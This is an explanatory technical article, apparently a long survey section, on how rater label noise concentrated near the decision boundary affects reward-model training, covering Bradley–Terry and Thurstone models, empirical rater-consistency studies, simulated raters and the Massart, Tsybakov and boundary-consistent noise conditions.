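# Label noise near the decision boundary and what it does to reward models

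## Reward models, rater labels and the decision boundary

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives each output of an AI system a score. Developers train it on labels from human raters so that outputs people judge better get higher scores, then use the scores in place of the raters to train the AI system. Some of the labels are wrong, which statisticians call label noise. The effect of this noise depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many.

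Raters err most on close calls, where two outputs are nearly equal in quality or a single output barely passes or barely fails. Methods for handling label noise often ignore this and assume that labels flip at random. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) attributes this assumption to researchers' still-poor understanding of how annotation errors arise.

### How developers train and use a reward model

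Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human judgments of its answers and train a reward model on those judgments. Finally, they generate new answers with the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A simpler use of a reward model is to sample several answers to one prompt and keep the one with the highest score. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single number.

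The most common label is a pairwise comparison, in which a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of rater disagreement, reproduces an example from a public dataset. The prompt is "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One answer is a 356-word numbered list of considerations, and the other says in 53 words that the choice is a matter of personal preference.

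A category label applies to a single output. For example, a user asks how to discipline a pet physically, the language model lists some ways, and a rater marks the answer acceptable or unacceptable. Such labels can also come from users' reactions. The reward model in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) learned from a million conversations with Meta's assistant, 10% of which carried a "love" reaction. *RLBFF* (2025) describes creating labels more crudely, by converting graded helpfulness ratings so that "perfectly" or "mostly" helpful became Yes and "slightly" or "not" helpful became No.

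### Where the correct label changes

Both kinds of label sort cases into two classes, so predicting either is a binary classification problem. When a rater compares outputs A and B, with true scores r(A) and r(B), the reward gap is Δ = r(A) − r(B). The correct label is A when Δ is positive and B when it is negative. For a category label, a quality threshold c replaces r(B), so Δ = r(A) − c, and the correct label is "acceptable" when Δ is positive. In both cases, the decision boundary is the set of cases where Δ = 0.

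*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) lets raters reject every response on offer. This "outside option" serves as the threshold, so a response counts as acceptable if its true reward is above zero, just as A counts as better than B if the reward gap between them is above zero. Symmetry fixes the boundary at zero in a comparison, since swapping A and B reverses both the gap and the label, but a quality threshold is a choice, and raters may place it differently. A scale with more than two grades also has more than one boundary. *WildReward* (2026), for example, sorts user feedback into four ordered categories and so has three.

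A case x is what the rater judges, either a prompt with two outputs, A and B, or a prompt with one output. Its clean label is the one the true scores imply, and its recorded label is the one the rater gave. The positive label is A for a pair and "acceptable" for a single output. The label probability p(x) is the chance that the recorded label is positive, and the flip rate ρ(x) is the chance that the recorded label differs from the clean one. If A is the better output and 70 of 100 raters would choose it, p(x) is 0.7 and ρ(x) is 0.3. If B is better and 30 of 100 would choose A, p(x) and ρ(x) are both 0.3. As long as flip rates stay below one half, the label probability is close to one half exactly when the flip rate is.

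A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to each case. A reward model becomes one when its user takes the sign of the difference between its scores as the label. The best classifier gives each case the label that raters would give more often. It still disagrees with the recorded label at a rate of ρ(x), because no rule can predict an individual slip. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that noise leaves this classifier unchanged if every flip rate is below one half, even when the rate varies from case to case, so the labels it gives are the clean ones.

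We can grade any other classifier in two ways. Its excess error is how much more often it disagrees with recorded labels than the best possible classifier does. Its sign error is the share of cases on which it disagrees with the clean label. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, makes the same distinction between disagreement with a noisy source and risk against the true function. On a case x where the classifier has the wrong sign, it disagrees with the recorded label with probability 1 − ρ(x), while the best classifier disagrees with probability ρ(x). Each such case therefore adds 1 − 2ρ(x) to the excess error, before averaging over all cases.

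Under uniform noise, where every case has the same flip rate ε, the excess error is (1 − 2ε) times the sign error. With ε at 0.2, a classifier that is wrong on 10% of cases has an excess error of 6%. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of cases but all of them are close calls with a flip rate of 0.45, the excess error is only 1%. A developer who can check a reward model only against recorded labels would hardly notice these mistakes.

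### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

To get from labels to scores, developers need a formula that connects the two. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which rests on an assumption about how raters' impressions vary and gives the chance that a rater prefers A to B as

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(Δ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ equals one half when the gap is zero and approaches 1 as the gap grows. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. This is one reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility.

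The formula also implies label noise, with a flip rate of σ(−|Δ|), which is 50% at a gap of zero, 27% at a gap of 1 and 5% at a gap of 3. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 labels from a Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of the recorded labels differed from the clean ones. That percentage depends on how many small gaps the simulated data contained, so it is not an estimate for human raters.

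Training then searches for scores that make the recorded labels probable. For each comparison the log loss is

loss = −log σ(score of the chosen output − score of the rejected output),

with the natural logarithm, and training lowers its average over the dataset. Suppose the reward model currently scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The predicted gap is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is 0.69. If the rater chose A, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the rater chose B, it is −log 0.31 = 1.17. The difference between the two losses is 0.8, exactly the predicted gap, so a label that contradicts the reward model costs more the further apart the two scores are. Category labels get the same treatment, with the score minus the threshold in place of the difference between two scores.

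### Two wrong labels in ten

The two tables below hold the same ten invented comparisons, in order of reward gap. Each has two wrong labels, so the overall error rate is 20% in both. Here the mistakes are scattered:

| Reward gap Δ | Clean label | Recorded label | |
|---:|:---:|:---:|:---|
| −3.5 | B | B | |
| −2.4 | B | A | wrong |
| −1.1 | B | B | |
| −0.6 | B | B | |
| −0.3 | B | B | |
| +0.2 | A | A | |
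| +0.8 | A | A | |
| +1.6 | A | B | wrong |
| +2.2 | A | A | |
| +3.0 | A | A | |

And here they fall on the two closest pairs:

| Reward gap Δ | Clean label | Recorded label | |
|---:|:---:|:---:|:---|
| −3.5 | B | B | |
| −2.4 | B | B | |
| −1.1 | B | B | |
| −0.6 | B | B | |
| −0.3 | B | A | wrong |
| +0.2 | A | B | wrong |
| +0.8 | A | A | |
| +1.6 | A | A | |
| +2.2 | A | A | |
| +3.0 | A | A | |

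The rows can also be read as ten single outputs, with A for "acceptable" and B for "unacceptable". Suppose a learner is given the order of the rows but not the position of the threshold, and puts the threshold where it contradicts the fewest recorded labels. With scattered mistakes, the learner chooses the true position, between −0.3 and +0.2, which contradicts two labels; every other position contradicts at least three. With the mistakes at the boundary, the true position also contradicts two labels, but a threshold one row higher or lower contradicts only one, so the learner chooses the wrong position. The damage is slight, because the learner misjudges only one output, whose quality is within 0.3 of the true threshold.

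Log loss reverses the ranking. If a reward model already has the true scores, the two scattered mistakes add 2.49 and 1.78 to the total loss, while the two mistakes at the boundary add 0.85 and 0.80. Scattered mistakes therefore push the model away from correct scores much more strongly.

Uniform noise produces the two patterns with equal probability, but raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model would produce the boundary pattern about 33 times as often as the scattered one. Under that model, each flip multiplies the probability of a set of labels by e^(−|Δ|), so the scattered pair of flips multiplies it by e^(−4) and the pair at the boundary by e^(−0.5).

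### What "wrong" means without a fact to check

The tables apply only where true scores exist. A fact determines those scores for a sum or a date, but nothing determines them for the necklace question. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, cautions that preference data are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are.

Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of outputs. After setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, they found that raters preferred opposite outputs in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. They attributed most of this disagreement to vague prompts or to personal taste in things like length and format, and little of it to careless rating. They based this on their own reading of samples, on which they agreed with one another only moderately.

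One response is to reserve the word "error" for labels that a rater gave for a bad reason. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) counts sloppiness, misread instructions and interface faults as such reasons, and treats all other disagreement as real variation in human judgment. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly limits "noise" to unwanted variation that hides the true label. The distinction is sound but hard to apply, because a recorded label doesn't show why the rater chose it. A distracted rater and a rater who likes short answers both click on the 53-word reply. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, major public preference datasets keep only one rater's label or one consensus label per example, so they don't even show whether raters disagreed.

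Whether labels on ambiguous items are more likely to be wrong depends on how error is defined, as an experiment by Chew and colleagues shows. Four annotators judged 500 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence follows from the other. Two months later, they reviewed the pooled judgments without knowing who had made them. Labels on ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error when measured against the consensus, but about a third lower odds when measured against the annotator's own later verdict. The ninefold figure is partly a product of the method, because the researchers used the labelling patterns themselves to identify ambiguous items.

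Which standard to use depends on the raters' role. The philosophical paper *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to new cases, in which case the designers can overrule any label they disagree with. They may instead provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. A dissenting label can be wrong about a fact, but in a poll of a community it is part of the result. Or raters may have authority as a representative sample of the public, and can then settle a dispute even if it has no correct answer.

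From here on, the true scores follow the facts where facts settle which response is better. Elsewhere they follow the population of raters that the developer means to represent, so Δ is positive when most of that population, reading carefully, would choose A. A recorded label is wrong when it differs from the label that Δ implies, whether the rater made a mistake or disagreed with the majority. If 45 of 100 careful raters prefer B on a question that no fact settles, their labels count as flips even though those raters made no mistake. This convention is coarser than that of Menon and colleagues, who allow clean labels to be uncertain and count only the additional uncertainty as noise.

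Under the same convention, flip rates are below one half unless the text states otherwise. This assumption can fail when the correct label depends on a fact and most raters share a bias, such as a preference for confident but false answers. Collecting more labels from the same raters then only reinforces the mistake. Accurate labels can also measure the wrong thing. The reward model trained on "love" reactions gave high scores to warm farewells and was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, which correcting for label noise would not have fixed.

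Noise near the boundary raises three questions. How many labels does it take to find the boundary when the mistakes cluster around it? What do a reward model's scores and probabilities mean when the flip rate changes with the gap? Do losses designed to withstand wrong labels still help when most of the wrong labels are on close calls?

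## Why raters err most on close calls

Under the Bradley–Terry model, flip rates fall as the reward gap grows. The psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of judgment explains why. In his model, a person forms an impression of each item's quality, with some random error, and reports which impression is stronger. A small error can reverse the result only when the comparison is close.

### From an uncertain impression to a label

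Suppose a rater compares outputs A and B. The rater's impression of A is its true score plus a random error, r(A) + e_A, and the impression of B is r(B) + e_B. The rater picks the output that seems better. If A is truly better by Δ, the rater picks B only when e_B − e_A is greater than Δ. This error difference only has to exceed 0.1 when the gap is 0.1, but it has to exceed 3 when the gap is 3.

The flip rate is therefore the chance that the errors favour the worse output by more than the gap |Δ|. If errors are equally likely to favour either output, this chance is one half when the gap is zero and falls as the gap grows. For a category label, the rater needs only one impression, r(A) + e, and marks output A acceptable when it exceeds the threshold c. The label is wrong when the error e is in the direction of c and larger than the distance between r(A) and c.

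The distribution of the errors determines how fast the flip rate falls. Thurstone assumed normal errors, which follow a bell curve. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model from errors with a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The difference between two independent standard Gumbel errors follows the logistic distribution, so the chance that the rater picks A is exactly σ(Δ).

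Near the boundary, the logistic and normal distributions give similar flip rates. If the error differences have the same standard deviation, the flip rate at a gap of 4 is 1.8% under the logistic distribution and 1.4% under the normal one. At a gap of 8, the difference is much larger, with one flip in about 3,000 labels under the logistic distribution and one in about 190,000 under the normal one. Either way, the model predicts almost no mistakes on very clear cases.

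Khorasani and colleagues also let the size of the errors differ between prompts, because an unclear request makes any two answers harder to compare. If q is the size of the errors for a given prompt, the chance of picking A becomes σ(Δ/q). Doubling both the reward gap Δ and q leaves this chance the same, so the labels carry information only about the ratio. The reward gap therefore has no fixed unit, and whether a pair is close depends on the size of the rater's errors. A pair with a gap of 1 has a flip rate of 27% for a rater with q = 1 and 12% for an expert whose errors are half as large.

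### A strict ordering plus noise is the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model can be read as describing inherently random preferences or, equally well, a strict ordering that raters report with errors. *Learning from binary labels with instance-dependent noise* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2018) gives this equivalence as an example and credits the observation to Du and Cai (2015).

To derive it, let the clean label be A whenever Δ is positive and B whenever Δ is negative, without exception. Then let each label flip with probability

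ρ = 1 / (1 + e^|Δ|).

If Δ is positive, the recorded label is A unless the rater flips it, so

p = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^Δ) = e^Δ / (1 + e^Δ) = σ(Δ).

If Δ is negative, the recorded label is A only when the rater flips it. Since |Δ| is now −Δ,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)) = σ(Δ).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rater picks A with probability σ(Δ) on both sides of the boundary. The rater flips 12% of labels at both Δ = 2 and Δ = −2, picking A 88% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second.

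When 12% of labels favour B, every rater may agree that A is better but choose B by mistake 12% of the time, or 12% of raters may really prefer B. Asking the same raters again can help separate these explanations, because raters who prefer B should choose it again more often than raters who chose it by mistake.

The Bradley–Terry log loss used to train reward models already allows for raters erring more often on close calls. An analyst who treats Bradley–Terry labels as clean and then adds noise near the boundary counts that noise twice. At a reward gap of 1, a rater picks the better output with probability 0.73. If the same noise is applied again, the recorded label is right when neither stage flips it or both do, so the probability falls to 0.73² + 0.27² = 0.61.

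Menon and colleagues allow any flip rate that falls with distance from the boundary, a family they call boundary-consistent noise. When the ordering is strict, the label probability still rises with the reward gap, but it need not follow the logistic curve σ.

### Careless slips and different thresholds

Raters also make mistakes that have nothing to do with closeness. They click the wrong button, lose concentration or misread which answer is which. Suppose a rater forms a preference as before and then records the opposite with probability ε. The recorded label is A if the rater prefers A and doesn't slip, or prefers B and slips:

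p = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε(1 − σ(Δ)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ).

The flip rate is then ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(−|Δ|). It is still one half at the boundary, because reversing a 50/50 choice leaves it 50/50, but it never falls below ε. The formula also describes a rater who, in a fraction 2ε of cases, ignores the outputs and guesses at random.

Category labels have a further source of noise because raters can disagree about the threshold. Suppose half the raters set theirs 1 point too high and the other half 1 point too low. The label probability is the average of σ(Δ − 1) and σ(Δ + 1). This table gives the flip rates:

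| Size of reward gap | Impression errors only | With 10% careless slips | With thresholds 1 point too high or too low |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 40.2% | 40.2% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 31.0% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 11.4% | 2.7% |

When the gap is 1 or less, careless slips and different thresholds are almost impossible to tell apart. At a gap of 4, careless slips multiply the flip rate by more than six, while different thresholds add less than one percentage point. To find out how careless the raters are, a developer should therefore look at their labels on clear cases.

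The boundary stays in place in these examples because the slips are symmetric and the thresholds are right on average. If every rater is too strict by half a point, the boundary in the labels moves by half a point, and most labels between the two positions are wrong. The boundary also moves if slips are more common in one direction. Suppose raters approve 20% of the outputs they meant to reject, and reject 10% of those they meant to approve. Menon and colleagues' formula for such noise gives an approval probability of 0.2 + 0.7σ(Δ). This equals 0.55 at the true threshold and falls to one half only at Δ = −0.29, so raters approve most outputs just below the threshold.

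Developers can cancel raters' habit of picking the first answer by randomizing the order, but only when raters compare answers rather than judge a single output.

### Human labels by strength of preference

Testing the model directly would require the true reward gaps, which nobody can observe, so researchers ask raters how much better the chosen output is. The answers reflect the gap the rater perceived, including any error that flipped the label, so a rater who badly misjudges a pair can call the worse output "much better".

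The best-known figures come from *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of language models. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons, with a statement of strength for each, and trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. From each weekly batch it held out 1,000 comparisons as a test set. Each reward model agreed with the raters as follows on its own kind of data:

| Rater's stated preference | Helpfulness | Safety |
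|:---|---:|---:|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

These percentages reflect errors by both the reward model and the raters, but they still put an upper limit on the raters' error rate, because even the best classifier disagrees with recorded labels as often as raters flip them. An accuracy of 94.3% means that, apart from sampling error, raters flipped at most 5.7% of the safety labels they called "significantly better". For helpfulness the limit is 19.3%. In the bottom row it is about 45%, which is too high to tell us much. A reward model may do badly there because the labels are noisy, because it can't detect subtle differences, or both. *Llama 2* does report that raters also agreed with one another more often on distinct pairs.

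The same limit applies to careless slips, because the flip rate never falls below ε. Among the clearest safety comparisons, ε was at most about 6%. It may have been higher in other comparisons if distracted raters tended to report weaker preferences. The limit also fails where most raters share a mistake, because the reward model learns the mistake and its predictions match their labels.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measures how often raters repeat their own choices. Participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to notes about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again in 34 of the 46 pairs where they had called it "much better" (74%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better" (59%).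 Differences in taste between people can't explain these changes, since everyone judged answers to their own questions. But the sample is so small that the 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 22 points, even if the 75 comparisons count as independent.

The repeat rates give a rough estimate of how often people flip. If a rater flips with probability ρ, independently on each occasion, the two labels agree with probability (1 − ρ)² + ρ², so repeat rates of 74% and 59% correspond to flip rates of about 15% and 29%. These figures probably overstate how often participants reversed a preference, because answering "about the same" the second time also counted as a change. If participants remembered some of their choices, the figures are too low. The researchers concluded that the slight preferences were too unstable to use and built their reward model from the 291 clear ones, out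 of 673 strict preferences.

*DesignPref* (2025) finds the same pattern among professional designers, who each rated 600 pairs of user-interface designs. Across 20 types of screen, such as login screens and social media feeds, designers agreed more often about which design was better on the types where they more often expressed strong preferences (correlation 0.774). The designers differed widely in how large a difference they needed to see before stating a strong preference, so one designer's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". This makes the stated strength of a preference a poor measure of the gap between two designs when a developer pools labels from many people. Averaging by screen type evens out some of this variation, though screen types may differ in other ways.

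Published datasets can hide mistakes on close calls. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes an Nvidia dataset, reports agreement between raters as weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The raw labels scored 0.489. Keeping only the three most similar labels for each task raised agreement above 0.79. This filter was meant to remove outliers, but it also removes evidence of how often raters disagree. The 40,476 comparisons in the dataset's successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), score 0.890.

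Kappa can be high even when raters often choose opposite responses on close calls, because the measure squares the distance between two ratings. The scale runs from −3 for a strong preference for one response to +3 for a strong preference for the other. If one rater answers −1 and another +1, they prefer opposite responses, but the squared distance is only 4. It is also 4 for raters who answer −3 and −1, who agree on the better response.

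It is also impossible to tell from a simple agreement rate where raters make their mistakes. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an online study in which 50 participants agreed with the labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, 56.1% of the time. Suppose that both sets of raters flipped labels independently and at the same rates. If every pair had the same flip rate, that rate would be 33%. At the other extreme, 88% of the pairs could be coin tosses and the rest free of error, for an average flip rate of 44%. Agreement of 56.1% is consistent with both possibilities and anything in between.

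### Mistakes on clear cases

People also make mistakes too large to be explained by a small error of perception. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) used two public datasets to compare ratings that the same person gave to the same or nearly the same thing on a 100-point scale. They counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent. In PRISM, which contains ratings of AI answers, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 pairs were.

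Some of the differences are enormous. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another scored two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0, although the requests differed mainly in wording. With a threshold at 50, each person's ratings would have fallen on both sides of the boundary, even though the cases were clear.

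The closest thing to a flip rate on clear cases comes from four pairs of PluriHarms prompts in which Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful. In 31 of 392 observations (7.9%), the same person rated the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. This figure omits smaller reversals and relies on only four pairs and the researchers' own judgment of which prompt was worse. People rated the prompts one at a time, and might have made fewer mistakes if they had seen them side by side. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers can be easier.

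Whether the two-part formula covers such cases is disputed. A defender can say that ε absorbs whatever the impression model leaves out, and that noise models with separate parameters for each rater or item can absorb the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the causes need different remedies. A person who sees reasons on both sides and chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, which a reward model can reasonably learn. A person with no opinion supplies no information, and one who responds to the wording supplies information about the wording. They also reject inattention as a full explanation, because people who passed attention checks still gave inconsistent answers.

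Their evidence for these causes is weaker than their evidence for the inconsistencies themselves. They classified 44 cases in which someone gave different scores to an identical exchange in PRISM, and attributed 25 to the person having no real opinion. But their scheme relies on content to distinguish a missing opinion from one formed on the spot. They found that all the inconsistencies on generic content reflected missing opinions, which therefore follows partly from the definition.

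The inconsistencies in PluriHarms weren't symmetric, which is more worrying for the formula. People who were more inconsistent than the median gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If their lower ratings are mistakes, the noise moves the boundary as well as blurring it. Part of this pattern may be a ceiling effect, though, because someone who rates almost everything between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

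After participants had picked an answer, Wu sometimes showed them the other one on the next page, described it as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants noticed only 9% of 200 such swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. They no longer had the two answers side by side, so noticing a swap depended on memory. The experiment shows that people are not firmly committed to their choices, but it doesn't show that their original choices were wrong. In a parallel test, Wu found that language models acting as judges accepted a false account of their choice more readily when their original preference was weak.

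Systematic biases can also produce mistakes on clear cases. Suppose a rater likes long answers and adds an undeserved half point for every extra hundred words. If answer A is better by 1 point but answer B is 300 words longer, the rater perceives a gap of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and picks the worse answer 62% of the time.

A reward model can favour longer answers without learning to do so from raters, so its scores are not reliable evidence that the raters have a length bias. In Wu's experiments, a reward model trained on the original HH-RLHF labels gave slightly higher scores to longer answers, with a correlation of 0.16. When Wu reversed half the labels at random, so that they carried no information about quality, the correlation rose to 0.39. Detecting a length bias in people requires comparing their own choices between answers of equal quality but different length.

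### Raters in simulation

Researchers can't observe true scores in human data, so they often test methods on simulated raters. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced an influential benchmark of this kind for robot-control tasks. Its simulated rater compares two short clips of a robot's behaviour. A clip's true score is the sum of the rewards the task gives at each step.

The program produces a label in stages. It discards the pair if both clips score below a minimum, as a person might decline to choose between two failures. If the scores differ by less than a set amount, it records a tie. Otherwise it draws a preference from the Bradley–Terry model with probability σ(βΔ), where β measures how precise the rater is and plays the part of 1/q. Finally, it reverses the preference with probability ε. For pairs that pass the first two stages, the label probability is

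p = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(βΔ),

the two-part formula again, with an adjustable scale. With β = 1 and ε = 0.1, a pair with a gap of 2 has the 19.5% flip rate in the table above. If the program records ties for all gaps below 0.5, it removes the pairs on which impression errors alone would flip more than 38% of labels.

Another setting makes the rater short-sighted by giving less weight to earlier steps. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the first step of a 25-step clip counts for 8% as much as the last. Such a rater can overlook a large early difference between two clips and prefer the worse one every time, which is a systematic mistake, unlike the random reversals from ε.

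Lee and colleagues tested simulated raters with one flaw each. One had β = 1 and no careless slips, so its mistakes clustered at the boundary. Another perceived every pair correctly but flipped labels uniformly at random, with ε = 0.1. The two learning algorithms they tested often performed poorly with either rater. The results don't show which kind of noise is worse, because the raters' error rates can differ. The careless rater flips 10% of labels in every task, while the imprecise rater's error rate depends on how many close pairs the task produces.

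A correct label on a close pair can be less useful than a tie. On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, algorithms learned better from a simulated rater that declared ties between similar clips than from one that always picked the better clip.

Researchers still use this design. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained simulated robots for users with different tastes, using both perfect labels and labels with B-Pref noise. In an experiment with 12 simulated users, noise reduced average satisfaction with their new method from 0.51 to 0.39 in one task, but satisfaction rose slightly in the other three tasks. They ran each condition only three times, so the small increases may be chance.

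Simulated raters of this kind are useful because the experimenter knows every true score and can count every flip. Their weakness is that someone has to choose β and ε. B-Pref's ε of 0.1 is above the 6% limit for the clearest safety comparisons in *Llama 2* but well below the 19% limit for helpfulness. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no single flaw matches real people exactly, and suggest combining several. Even a combined rater in their design has one β for all pairs, whereas Khorasani and colleagues expect the size of human errors to vary by prompt.

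## Four noise conditions compared

Lee and colleagues needed an exact formula for the flip rate to simulate a rater. Learning theorists usually assume only a restriction on the flip rates and prove results for every kind of noise that satisfies it, so they don't need to know the true formula. Uniform noise, the Massart condition and the Tsybakov condition restrict how noisy labels can be, while boundary-consistent noise restricts which labels can be the noisiest.

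### What each condition requires

Under uniform noise, which Angluin and Laird introduced in 1988 as random classification noise, every case has the same flip rate:

ρ(x) = ε for every x, with ε below 1/2.

With ε = 0.2, raters pick the better output 80% of the time whether the reward gap is 0.01 or 10. The label probability therefore jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at the boundary.

The Massart condition lets the flip rate vary but puts a ceiling on it. For some distance γ above zero,

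|p(x) − 1/2| ≥ γ for every x.

The distance of p(x) from 1/2 is 1/2 − ρ(x), so the flip rate ρ(x) can be at most 1/2 − γ. If γ is 0.1, raters may flip up to 40% of the labels on any case, and the rate may vary across cases in any pattern. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) likens this to an adversary who chooses the flip probability for each case within that limit. A single case above the limit violates the condition, which Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, consider too rigid for data that include blurry images or ambiguous text.

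The Tsybakov condition allows flip rates arbitrarily close to one half but requires such cases to be rare. In the form that Hanneke and colleagues use,

share of cases with |p(x) − 1/2| ≤ t is at most C · t^(α/(1−α)), for every t > 0,

where C is a constant and the noise exponent α lies between 0 and 1. Every label probability is within 1/2 of 1/2, so C has to be at least 2^(α/(1−α)). With this smallest possible constant, the condition sets the following limits:

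| Noise exponent α | Power of t | Largest share with p between 0.45 and 0.55 | Largest share with p between 0.495 and 0.505 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 1/9 | 77% | 60% |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 32% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2/3 | 2 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.01% | 0.000001% |

A larger constant loosens all these limits, so the share at any single t cannot refute the condition. The condition concerns how fast the share shrinks as t does. At α = 1/2, a range one tenth as wide may hold one tenth as many cases, while at α = 0.1 it may still hold more than three quarters as many.

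Tsybakov's condition fails when some comparisons are exact ties. If 5% of comparisons are between two equally good outputs, the share with a preference probability within t of 1/2 never falls below 5%, however small t is, so no α above zero fits. *Beyond Tsybakov* (2025) proposes a weaker condition that counts a near-even case only if the classifier under study gets it wrong, so near-even cases that every candidate classifier gets right don't affect whether it holds.

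Hanneke and colleagues add to both conditions the requirement that the best possible classifier be among those the learner can choose. For a reward model, this means the network must be able to represent the true boundary.

Under boundary-consistent noise, the flip rate is a function of the reward gap Δ, and it never falls as Δ approaches zero from either side. The rates can differ between the two sides, so raters can be more reliable on bad outputs than on good ones. Menon and colleagues also let the flip rate depend on the label, which requires an extra condition described below.

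Each of the first three conditions implies the next. Uniform noise satisfies the Massart condition with γ = 1/2 − ε. Any noise that satisfies the Massart condition also satisfies the Tsybakov condition for every α below 1, because no cases have a label probability within t of 1/2 when t is smaller than γ. Boundary-consistent noise includes uniform noise, because a constant flip rate never rises with distance from the boundary, but it overlaps only partly with Massart and Tsybakov noise.

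### How much noise there is and where it lies

The two raters in this invented example judge the same pairs:

| Size of reward gap | Share of pairs | First rater's flip rate | Second rater's flip rate |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 0.5 | 20% | 45% | 5% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 20% | 35% | 15% |
| 1 to 2 | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 to 3 | 20% | 15% | 35% |
| Above 3 | 20% | 5% | 45% |

Both raters flip 25% of labels overall and satisfy the Massart condition with γ = 0.05. They also have the same share of cases at every distance from 1/2, so they can't be distinguished by the Tsybakov condition either. But only the first rater's noise is boundary-consistent, because the first rater errs most on close calls and the second errs most on the clearest cases.

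Boundary-consistent noise has the opposite limitation, because it doesn't restrict how many pairs are close calls. A rater who follows the Bradley–Terry model flips more than 45% of labels when the gap is below about 0.2. If the gaps in a dataset follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, only 1.6% of pairs are that close, compared with 96% if the standard deviation is 0.1. This rater's noise is boundary-consistent in both datasets.

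Noise near the decision boundary can violate the Tsybakov condition. Suppose a rater guesses whenever the gap is below 0.5, so the flip rate there is exactly one half. If 20% of pairs fall in that range, 20% of label probabilities equal 1/2, and the condition fails for every α.

The Tsybakov condition limits only the share of cases with high flip rates, but writers on label noise often treat it as a description of noise near the boundary. Diochnos, for example, lists Tsybakov noise as depending on a case "commonly through its proximity to the decision boundary". Huang, Salgia and Zhao (2019), in *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings*, describe the Massart condition as a jump in the label probability at the boundary, and the Tsybakov exponent as a measure of how steeply the probability crosses 1/2. Their description is accurate when the label probability moves steadily away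 from 1/2 on both sides of the boundary, as it does under the Bradley–Terry model, but not for the second rater in the table.

Two different conditions are called the Tsybakov condition. The more common version limits the share of near-even cases, so a proof that uses only this version applies equally to noise far from the boundary. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) uses a version that bounds the chance of a correct answer from below and above by functions of the distance from the boundary. It extends the idea to comparisons, where two arbitrarily close points must give arbitrarily noisy answers. Under the upper bound, raters must be unreliable on close calls. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies a condition of this kind. For gaps |Δ| up to 1, the chance of a correct label exceeds one half by at least 0.23|Δ| and at most 0.25|Δ|.

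### The Bradley–Terry case

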